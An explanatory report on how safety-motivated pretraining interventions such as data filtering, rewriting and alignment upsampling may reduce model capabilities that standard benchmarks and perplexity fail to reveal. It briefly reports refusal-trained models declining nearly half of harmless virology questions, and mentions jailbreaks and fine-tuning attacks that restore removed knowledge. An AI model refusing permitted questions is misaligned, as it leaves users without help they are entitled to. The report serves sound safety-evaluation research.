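# Capability costs of safety-shaped pretraining that standard benchmarks miss

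## What safety-shaped pretraining is and how its cost is usually measured

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers build it in stages, starting with pretraining, the longest, in which they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is a shorter stage on higher-quality or specialised text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion more, with longer passages and a richer mix. These two stages produce a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

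Safety-shaped pretraining is any change a developer makes for safety to the text of the first two stages, or to the way training uses that text. Developers intervene this early mainly because later interventions do not reliably remove capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews the attempts and concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the parameters, where a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or a little further training can bring it out. Unlearning methods edit a finished model to erase a subject, but erasing it fully without harming other abilities can be difficult. For this reason, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data instead in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

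Filtering pretraining data seems to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that models pretrained without text on dual-use biology withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards failed within several hundred. It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering is effective and selective in protein models, but that its effects do not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

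### The interventions

Document filtering removes whole documents from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues first search every document for terms on a keyword blocklist. More than 90% of documents pass this search, and a small trained classifier judges the rest, which contain several listed terms. For a stricter filter, developers can skip the classifier and remove everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents in their corpus. Both versions also remove some harmless documents (false positives). Researchers usually replace the removed documents with other text so that the filtered and unfiltered models train on the same amount.

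Token filtering keeps the document and suppresses only the flagged words. Rathi and Radford try two forms. In loss masking, the model still sees the flagged words as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank placeholder replaces them in the context, which excludes them more completely but makes the context less coherent. A related technique leaves the flagged text unchanged but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that one training run can then yield two models, one with the capability and one without.

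Rewriting replaces unsafe text with a safer version that should preserve its information. In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites web pages in formats such as lessons and conversations. One example turns a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent tells a child that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The opening printed in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. For the most harmful pages, the same project creates dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and essays on why the request was wrong.

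Tagging leaves unsafe text in the corpus and marks it. Maini and colleagues scatter a special warning token through each unsafe passage, and during generation a search procedure discards continuations in which that token looks likely. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) puts a marker before each hazardous sentence during continued pretraining, then fine-tunes the model to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse without it. The model keeps the hazardous knowledge by design, which Chen and colleagues consider a weakness because a jailbreak might reach it.

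Alignment upsampling adds text to the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues generate documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, in forms ranging from research papers to science fiction, and mix them in until they make up about 1% of the tokens. *Alignment midtraining* applies the same idea later, to an existing base model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the usual recipe as equal parts synthetic documents and ordinary pretraining text.

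### Loss, perplexity and the standard benchmarks

Reports of how much these interventions reduce capability mostly use two kinds of measurement. One is loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, that token's surprisal is −ln *p* nats. Loss is the average surprisal over all tokens in a test text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss.

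If a model gives the four tokens of a test text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22 nats. Their average, the loss, is 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2, which is the uncertainty of a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. If filtering halved the third probability to 0.05, the loss would rise to 1.32 and the perplexity to about 3.8. Lower is better for both. Both values depend on the test text. Rathi and Radford, whose filter targets medicine, measure loss separately on medical articles, biology articles and papers from unrelated fields. Chen and colleagues report perplexity on prose and on code.

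The other kind is the standard benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Seven benchmarks recur in this literature. The sample items below were invented to illustrate the style of each test.

| Test | What it asks | Item in the same style |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option questions in 57 subjects, among them law, history, philosophy and biology | Which part of a cell makes most of its ATP: nucleus, mitochondrion, ribosome or Golgi body? |
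| ARC | Multiple-choice school science, in an easy and a challenge set | Which change turns liquid water into vapour: freezing, melting, evaporation or condensation? |
| PIQA | Which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work | To stop a door slamming, wedge a cloth under it, or drape a cloth over the handle? |
| HellaSwag | Which of four endings plausibly continues a description of an activity | A man fills a kettle and lights the stove. Does he wait for it to boil, or climb into it? (two of four endings) |
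| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage, which people can guess only from the whole passage | A story introduces a dog called Biscuit and ends, some sentences later, "She opened the gate and called for ..." |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic in words | A baker sells 12 loaves at $3 and 5 cakes at $8. How much does she take? |
| PopQA | Short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure | In which city was a certain minor nineteenth-century composer born? |

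Raw scores on the multiple-choice tests need correcting for chance, because guessing alone would score about 25% on a four-option test and 50% on PIQA. A model that scores 33% with four options is only 8 points above chance. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of the above-chance score that remains after filtering.

### The usual claim, and what a hidden cost would be

On measures like these, most studies find little or no loss. O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", and Chen and colleagues find no significant drop on any of their harmless tests, though their mathematics results were noisier. Rathi and Radford see no noticeable degradation in the subjects they meant to keep. Maini and colleagues claim no loss on general tasks. Tice and colleagues do find a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over seven tests. They call it a minimal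 safety tax, meaning a small loss of capability in exchange for a gain in safety.

"Not observed", "not significant" and "not noticeable" all mean that no difference was found, and that result is only as informative as the test that produced it. O'Brien and colleagues partly concede this in their list of limitations, where they write that their filters remove a significant amount of data and that this may affect the model "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". They regard this as an engineering problem and expect better classifiers to reduce it.

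Their caveat raises a possibility but offers no evidence that any such effect occurred. To establish a hidden capability loss, one would have to show that some ability is worse in the model with the safety intervention than in a matched model, trained the same way except for that intervention. One would also have to show that the benchmarks and perplexities the developer reported do not reveal the loss.

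Suppose a filter aimed at nerve agents also removes pages on pesticide poisoning in livestock, and the model becomes less useful to farm vets. MMLU and HellaSwag contain almost nothing on this subject, so their scores don't change and the capability loss is hidden. If the developer had published a veterinary toxicology test that showed the drop, the loss would be just as real, but it would be visible. If the filtered model answered vets' questions as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model, there would be no loss in that subject, however many pages were removed. So neither a count of deleted documents nor an unchanged benchmark score can show whether the filter caused a capability loss.

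### Lost ability and refusal

Many tests mark a model wrong both when it lacks the answer and when it declines to give it. Lee and colleagues separate these cases by asking several versions of one 14-billion-parameter model hazardous biology questions, without answer options, and having another language model sort the replies. The starting model answered 42.7% correctly. The version trained to refuse answered 2.0% correctly and refused 94.7%. The version treated with RMU, an unlearning method, answered 8.4% correctly, refused 0.4%, and got 91.2% wrong. Counting only correct answers makes the last two versions look similar and hides the difference in how they fail. Both interventions come after pretraining, but the same distinction applies to any intervention.

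Refusals can also be confused with missing knowledge on harmless questions, where the confusion matters more for measuring cost. On virology questions from MMLU, also in open-ended form, the starting model answered 34.3% correctly, the refusal-trained model 21.7% and the unlearned model 24.7%. The refusal-trained model declined 48.2% of these questions and the unlearned model declined none. A user can see a refusal and take the question elsewhere, but a wrong answer comes without warning. A developer can loosen an overcautious refusal policy in post-training, but has to supply missing knowledge through more training or by putting the relevant text into the prompt.

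Filtering mainly risks reducing a model's ability, especially its knowledge of facts. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Rewriting and tagging can affect both ability and willingness to answer, especially where the new text includes refusals, so Maini and colleagues test for excessive refusal separately from the standard benchmarks.

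### What developers disclose

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from research models, and it is harder to establish what commercial developers do. Rathi and Radford state that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues, writing in August 2025, also list Anthropic among the developers that mention such efforts. They found that none of these developers gave precise details of what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged the result.

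Reflection's more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is only a little more informative. It describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its account of safety filtering lists the removal of duplicates, sexual or other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data, but doesn't state how much was removed or give any measured effect on capabilities. It leaves harm-specific detection for future models.

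The Chinese developer Moonshot has been more open about deliberately reducing a capability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's explanation of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits frank and unusual for a launch post. But the launch post on the company's Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cut may have affected only post-training, not pretraining.

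Developers of biological models say more clearly what they exclude. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi), and that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. According to AISI, developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing weights openly. But even for Evo 2, where the excluded category is public, nobody has established how the model would have performed without the filter.

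## Why average scores and perplexity can miss a real loss

Finding a loss of ability requires comparing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, but that comparison may not be enough. It usually relies on a few averages over thousands of questions or millions of tokens, and an average can barely change even when performance on a small part of the data falls sharply.

### Dilution

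In an average, each part of a test counts in proportion to its size. If a subject makes up a share *w* of the questions, and a filter changes the model's score in that subject by *d*, then

change in the average = *w* × *d*

as long as the other scores stay the same. If several subjects change at once, their contributions add up.

MMLU has 14,042 test questions. Suppose a filter lowers a model's score from 60% to 40% in a subject with 100 questions. Those questions make up 0.71% of the test (100 ÷ 14,042), so the 20-point fall lowers the MMLU score by 0.14 points. That is much smaller than the test's sampling error, the variation that comes from using these questions instead of similar ones. For a model that gets about half the questions right, one standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 14,042), or 0.42 points. Even a fall from 100% to 0% in the subject would lower the MMLU score by only 0.71 points.

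The developer already has the data that would reveal the fall. On the 100 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 points (less if the developer compares their answers question by question), and a fall of 20 points is nearly three times that. But the developer must choose the subject before looking at the scores, because two equally good models will differ by more than two standard errors on two or three of MMLU's 57 subjects by chance. Someone who looks through all 57 afterwards will probably find a few apparent losses that are due to chance.

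Each further round of averaging dilutes the fall again:

| What the developer reports | Share of the damaged part | Change in that part | Change in the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, averaged over subjects | 1 in 57 (1.75%) | −20 points | −0.35 points |
| MMLU, averaged over questions | 100 in 14,042 (0.71%) | −20 points | −0.14 points |
| Average of seven tests, one of them MMLU | 0.10% | −20 points | −0.02 points |
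| Loss on a large held-out text | 0.1% of tokens | +0.4 nats | +0.0004 nats |

In the last row, a rise of 0.4 nats is a serious deterioration within the domain. The model now typically gives the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability it gave before, and perplexity in the domain is up by about half. But if the loss over the whole text was 2.5, it rises by only 0.0004, which moves the overall perplexity from 12.182 to 12.187. A trend line in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post by Cotra and Denain (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR, shows OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of held-out text falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that pace, 0.0004 is about a week's progress, although the comparison is rough because the texts differ.

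Dilution also happens inside a single passage. Most of the tokens in a page about a medicine are words that any competent model can predict, and the dose may be one token in 200. If the unfiltered model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.5 and the filtered model gives it 0.05, the loss on that token rises by 2.3 nats, but the average loss over the passage rises by only 0.012. A user who asks the filtered model for the dose will usually get a wrong answer.

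Small gains elsewhere can cancel out the damage in an average. The text that researchers use to replace what they removed may make the model slightly better at everything else. If loss fell by 0.0005 nats on the other 99.9% of tokens, the overall average would improve even if loss in the damaged domain rose by 0.4 nats.

One remedy is to report perplexity separately for each domain. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected in *Paloma* that developers commonly report it on a single body of held-out text, even though any such text mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains. A loss in a subject without its own domain can still be diluted, and anyone reading 546 results has to allow for differences that arise by chance.

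### Seven benchmarks in one study

The alignment pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues are a useful case because they published every score as well as the average. They compared five versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the filtered version, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and documents that negatively portray intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which they replaced by repeating the remaining text.

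The other three versions kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. In one, the documents made up about 1% of all tokens throughout pretraining and midtraining. Another included about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only. The last used the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed half and half with earlier training text. The documents had the effect Tice and colleagues wanted. In questions about high-stakes choices, the base model trained on them throughout picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 45% for the unfiltered model.

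All five versions then went through the same post-training and seven tests. These included IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and CUTE, which checks whether it can handle the individual characters in words.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Documents added throughout | Documents added in midtraining | Documents added after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
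| ARC-Easy | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PIQA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| IFEval | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With documents added throughout, the average falls from 0.49 to 0.45, mostly because ARC-Easy falls from 0.85 to 0.74 and PIQA from 0.66 to 0.55. IFEval doesn't change. Guessing scores 0.50 on PIQA, so the unfiltered model was 16 points above chance and this one is 5 points above it, a loss of about two-thirds of the measurable ability. By the same measure, the loss on ARC-Easy is a little under a fifth. In the midtraining version, a 2-point gain on GSM8K offsets part of an 8-point fall on PIQA in the average.

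Tice and colleagues describe these regressions as "far from catastrophic" and give several reasons for caution. The creators of DCLM, the web corpus behind all five versions, tuned it heavily on MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. Adding almost any text not tuned this way might therefore lower those four scores. The table fits this explanation fairly well. With documents added throughout, scores fall by an average of 7 points on the four tuned tests and 1 point on the other three. If this explanation is right, ordinary text would have lowered the scores about as much as the alignment documents did, and part of the fall is the loss of an advantage specific to these tests.

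Adding documents throughout also reshuffled the training data, which may have affected the scores too. But reshuffling can't explain why MMLU fell from 0.53 to 0.47 in the two late versions, which started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues write that MMLU stayed largely consistent and that factual recall shows no obvious damage. That is a fair description of the version with documents throughout, which scored 0.51, but it understates the drop in the other two.

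The cause of the MMLU fall is unclear. The version trained on about ten times as many of the documents fell least, which might suggest that their content wasn't the cause. But text seen late in training may have more effect, as it did on the base models' alignment. The falls are much too large to come from the choice of questions. They could still come from variation between training runs, which Tice and colleagues couldn't measure because each run took about 20,000 H100 hours and they trained each version only once.

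### Subjects that no test covers

When a test contains nothing on a subject, the subject's share *w* is zero, so even a large loss there has no effect on the average. For example, the filtered version in the table was trained without almost a tenth of the original text, and its average fell by one point. The missing text was about AI, and the seven tests contain little on AI. MMLU has a machine-learning subject of roughly a hundred questions, but none of the tests is designed to cover topics such as robots in fiction or the public argument over automation. If the filter removed the model's knowledge of these topics, the table would look much as it does now.

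The filtered version's largest drop, 5 points, was on CUTE, which has no obvious connection with the removed text. The drop may be noise, or the repeated text may have contributed to it. Either way, the table gives much better evidence about unrelated skills than about the subject the filter targeted.

Perplexity also misses losses in subjects that the held-out text doesn't cover. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI computed its published loss figures on text from its own codebase. A model could therefore forget a good deal of toxicology or social history with hardly any effect on those figures. A developer can also accidentally create a gap in coverage by filtering the whole corpus before setting aside the held-out portion. That portion then has no text on the removed subject either, so perplexity measures the filtered model only on the kinds of text it has seen.

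If a developer sets the filter's threshold using the same benchmarks it later reports, those benchmarks would be even more likely to miss a real loss, because the threshold would be chosen to preserve the capabilities they cover, without checking any others.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Even a test on the right subject can show a loss only if the model had some ability in that subject to begin with. On PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the unfiltered model in the table answered 11% of the questions correctly. A filter that erased all the facts behind those correct answers could lower the score by only 11 points. Erasing a tenth of them would lower it by about 1 point, which is roughly the drop the table shows for three of the four altered versions. Because the published scores have two decimal places, a fall from 0.11 to 0.10 could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 2 points,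 and 2 points would be about a sixth of the unfiltered model's correct answers.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing about the subject can still score about 25% by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on a biology test of this kind, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. That was sensible for their purposes, but it left only about 25 points between the unfiltered model and guessing.

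Floor effects make it risky to apply results from small models to large ones. Tice and colleagues say that their models lack the long-context reasoning and tool use that more realistic tests would require, so their experiments could not have detected a loss of either. A much larger model trained on the same text would store many more rare facts, so it could lose more. It might also learn better from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. The loss at large scale could therefore be larger or smaller than in these experiments, and an unchanged score near the floor gives little evidence of which.

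The most capable models can lose some skill and still answer nearly every question on a test correctly. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete as models improved. A developer who filters a frontier model's training data and then runs the traditional tests may therefore learn very little from an unchanged score.

### Multiple-choice shortcuts

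A model can often do better than guessing on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, because people who write questions tend to leave clues in the options. WMDP-Bio, the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, has this problem. It is a public four-option test of knowledge related to biological weapons, meant as a harmless stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, and it covers topics such as reverse genetics and viral vectors. Choosing the longest option every time scores 46%, only about 4 points below the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the biology in the corpus.

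A little algebra gives an idea of how much a shortcut can hide. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and on the rest it uses a method that succeeds with probability *h*. Its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*h*. If a filter then removes all the knowledge, the score drops to *h*, which is a fall of *k*(1 − *h*). Take a model that knew 20% of the answers:

| How the model answers when it doesn't know | Score before | Score after | Visible fall |
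|---|---|---|---|
| It has no options to choose from and always fails | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| It guesses among four options | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| It picks the longest option | 57% | 46% | 11 points |

The lost knowledge is the same in each row. The calculation assumes that questions the model can answer without the shortcut are no more likely than the others to have a long correct answer. On WMDP-Bio, the developer wants the score to fall, so the shortcut makes the filter look less effective than it is. On a test of knowledge the model is supposed to keep, the same shortcut would make the loss look smaller than it is.

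O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of WMDP-Bio to correct for this. The robust version keeps the four options but leaves out questions that a model can get right through such shortcuts. The cloze version shows the model only the question. The evaluator then computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Since the options never appear together, the model can't pick one by comparing them. This method works only for questions that make sense without the options, which rules out most that begin "Which of the following".

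Both versions still have the floor, because choosing at random among four candidate answers will be right about a quarter of the time. In the cloze version, evaluators also have to adjust for answer length, because longer answers have more tokens and so tend to have a lower total probability.

Models may get good at a test's format regardless of what they know about its subject. Tice and colleagues included one billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that every version would be familiar with the format, and used the same questions again in post-training. This makes comparisons of small models fairer, since they might otherwise fail because they don't understand the task. But filtering out biology or discussions of AI doesn't remove this practice, which can keep a score up after the model has lost the knowledge behind it.

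Conversely, a model that gets worse at the multiple-choice format will appear to have lost knowledge it still has. This might explain why the late versions of the alignment-trained model lost 6 points on MMLU, which gives answer options, but 1 point or less on PopQA, which doesn't. The evidence is weak, though, because PopQA scores were already close to the floor. Giving the same models the MMLU questions without the options would be a better test.

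### What pretraining loss does and doesn't measure

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how far loss can be used as a measure of capability. They were discussing how to slow AI development, but their arguments are also relevant to filtering, because a developer who reports unchanged perplexity relies on much the same link between loss and capability.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression because a model that gives the next token probability *p* can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits. A better predictor, which has a lower loss, therefore needs fewer bits for the same text. Pachocki would like developers to compare their models by loss and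 to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. To start the process, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models.

Token-prediction loss has considerable strengths as a measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that it measures success at predicting tokens, not completing tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still matches the performance people perceive in practice. Loss doesn't hit a ceiling as old benchmarks do, and it draws on every token of a text, so it can register small overall changes that a test with a few thousand questions would miss.

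Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds it inadequate as the basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures he used. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher is better.

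| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss are 22 points apart, and GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss, scores below two of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper bound. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds something similar among reasoning models with public weights. At fixed base-model perplexity, their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other pretraining data.

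These figures are strong evidence that equal loss doesn't mean equal ability, but weaker evidence that loss misses damage from filtering. The gaps between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 opened up largely after pretraining, whereas a filter changes pretraining itself, which loss does measure. If researchers give a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart the same post-training, reinforcement learning is unlikely to account for much of the difference between them. For filtering, the choice of evaluation text matters more, because 0.4 nats of damage in one domain will show up clearly on text from that domain but not on a repository of code.

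Loss can also rise without any drop in useful ability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan warned that developers could get round a limit by training in a way that makes the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be very capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, because surprisal grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero.

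Something milder could happen in safety-shaped pretraining. A model trained on web pages rewritten as tidy lessons may have a higher loss on the original pages even if it has learned the same facts. If perplexity rises after rewriting or tagging, evaluators should therefore check whether the model also does worse on questions and tasks before treating the rise as lost capability.

Several other complaints about loss matter less here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that models with different tokenizers get different scores. If two models both have a total loss of 300 nats on a passage, but one divides it into 110 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 2.73 and 2.31. This is a serious obstacle to comparing models from different companies, but it doesn't affect two models that differ only in a filter, because they share a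 tokenizer. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI's held-out text is small, which would be a problem when looking for small differences.

A more basic problem is that loss rewards confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical property of Transformers, the design behind most language models, to prove that perplexity may be a poor guide for choosing between models. For example, suppose there are ten places in a text where the next token could be one of two words. An unfiltered model gives the correct word a probability of 0.6 every time, so its first choice is always right, and its average loss is 0.51. A filtered model gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 in nine places and 0.3 in the tenth, which depends on the removed subject. The filtered model gets the tenth word wrong, yet its average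 loss is much better, at 0.17.

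## Losses in harmless subjects close to the filtered one

If filtering out a subject (the target domain) harms a useful ability, the harm is most likely in harmless subjects that share the target's vocabulary and facts (adjacent domains). A filter for biological weapons, for example, is far more likely to weaken a model's knowledge of ordinary microbiology than its knowledge of poetry.

### Shared words and shared facts

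Words shared with the filtered subject cause false positives. A diagram by O'Brien and colleagues illustrates this with the advice "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens". The first stage of their filter flags the sentence because "pathogens" is on their blocklist, and the second-stage classifier, which takes the whole text into account, lets it through. But a classifier also has trouble distinguishing subjects that use the same terms for different purposes, as a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would.

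Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can cause a loss, because the documents it correctly removes may contain facts that harmless subjects also use. A paper on making a flu virus more transmissible may also explain how the virus enters cells, which matters to anyone designing an antiviral drug. If the filter removes the paper, the model loses one source of that harmless fact. How much that matters depends on how many other documents explain it. Textbook facts appear on thousands of pages, but a specialised fact may appear mainly in the papers that the filter is meant to catch.

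The two causes need different remedies. A better classifier reduces false positives, which is why O'Brien and colleagues treat over-removal as an engineering problem, but it doesn't restore the harmless facts in documents that the filter was right to remove. To keep those facts, a developer would have to remove only parts of those documents or add other text that teaches the same facts.

### What one biology filter removed

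O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from 15,231 papers on topics related to biological threats. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from the papers and discarded those it classified as irrelevant to biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. A term could stay on the list even if general biology papers accounted for up to 60% of its appearances. A random sample of the list includes many viruses, but also "taq dna polymerase", "firefly luciferase", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics", which are common terms in molecular biology and immunology.

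Their two main filters both used the blocklist alone during pretraining and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total. The filters differed only in midtraining, where the strong one again used the blocklist alone and removed 9.36% of documents, while the weak one passed flagged documents to the classifier and removed 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing something, so they set the classifier to reject any document it rated more than about 1% likely to be target material. A 50% cut-off would have removed only 2.02%.

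Most of what the blocklist removed was probably harmless. To provide training data for the classifier, Llama also labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. According to the published counts, it labelled only 11% of these as target material, even though it was instructed to include borderline cases. If those documents are representative, about 30 million of the roughly 35 million documents that the blocklist removed from pretraining were false positives. The classifier gives a similar estimate. With a 50% cut-off, it would have removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed. But the two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

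O'Brien and colleagues also print some of the midtraining documents that even the weak filter removed. Several have nothing to do with biology, such as a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a report on oil prices, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Others, from adjacent subjects, include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a news item on the immune cells that attack transplanted lungs, an article on combining antibiotics, and an explanation of a common error in single-cell RNA sequencing. A model meant to help gastroenterologists or transplant doctors would benefit from this kind of text.

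### Two biology subjects as a test of biology

To look for damage near the target, O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into a biology part and a non-biology part. The biology part consists of high-school and college biology, which they consider relevant to the target but harmless and worth keeping. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both parts because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, the test of target knowledge. The remaining 53 of the 57 subjects make up the non-biology part.

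The August 2025 version of the paper shows the scores for the two parts only in a bar chart and gives exact figures for MMLU as a whole. Those figures cover every combination of the two filtering methods. The WMDP-Bio column excludes questions that models can answer through shortcuts. The paper reports "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities" and describes the effects on general capabilities, which include biology in the chart, as minor.

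| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.37% | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% |
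| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% |

The weak filter looks very good on these benchmarks, since it lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 9 points and the MMLU score by only 0.1. In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised how little most benchmarks suffered when they removed about a tenth of the training data, which made them think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. The filtered models also did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. These passages were abstracts of research papers, which a model with little grasp of biology probably could not have used well.

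The two versions with the blocklist alone in midtraining both lost about 1.7 points on MMLU. The four subjects that the split counts as biology can't account for all of that. They contain only 720 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 5%, so their scores would need to fall by about 33 points, which is probably more than the unfiltered model's whole margin over guessing. The rest of the loss came from other subjects or from chance. Those subjects include anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, which are also close to the filtered subject but count as non-biology. Together they have 845 questions, so a 10-point fall in all four would lower the non-biology score by only about 0.6 points.

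Chance variation seems large enough to hide or mimic a loss of about a point. LAMBADA scores range from 47% to 54%, although the benchmark has no particular connection with biology. Using the classifier in both stages removed less harmless text than the weak filter did, but the MMLU score was almost a point lower. Another table in the paper lists an MMLU score of 45.70%, instead of 44.92%, for what appears to be the same unfiltered model. Compared with that higher score, the weak filter lowered MMLU by about 1 point, not 0.1.

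The high-school and college biology questions could reveal a general collapse in biological knowledge. There are 454 of them, so at scores near 50% the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points. A fall of 6 or 7 points would stand out, but a smaller one would be hard to detect. Their coverage is a larger problem. They cover cells, inheritance, evolution and ecology, which many documents explain without using two terms from the blocklist. Few cover immunology, clinical microbiology, gene therapy or laboratory methods, which are the harmless subjects most at risk because the listed terms are common in them.

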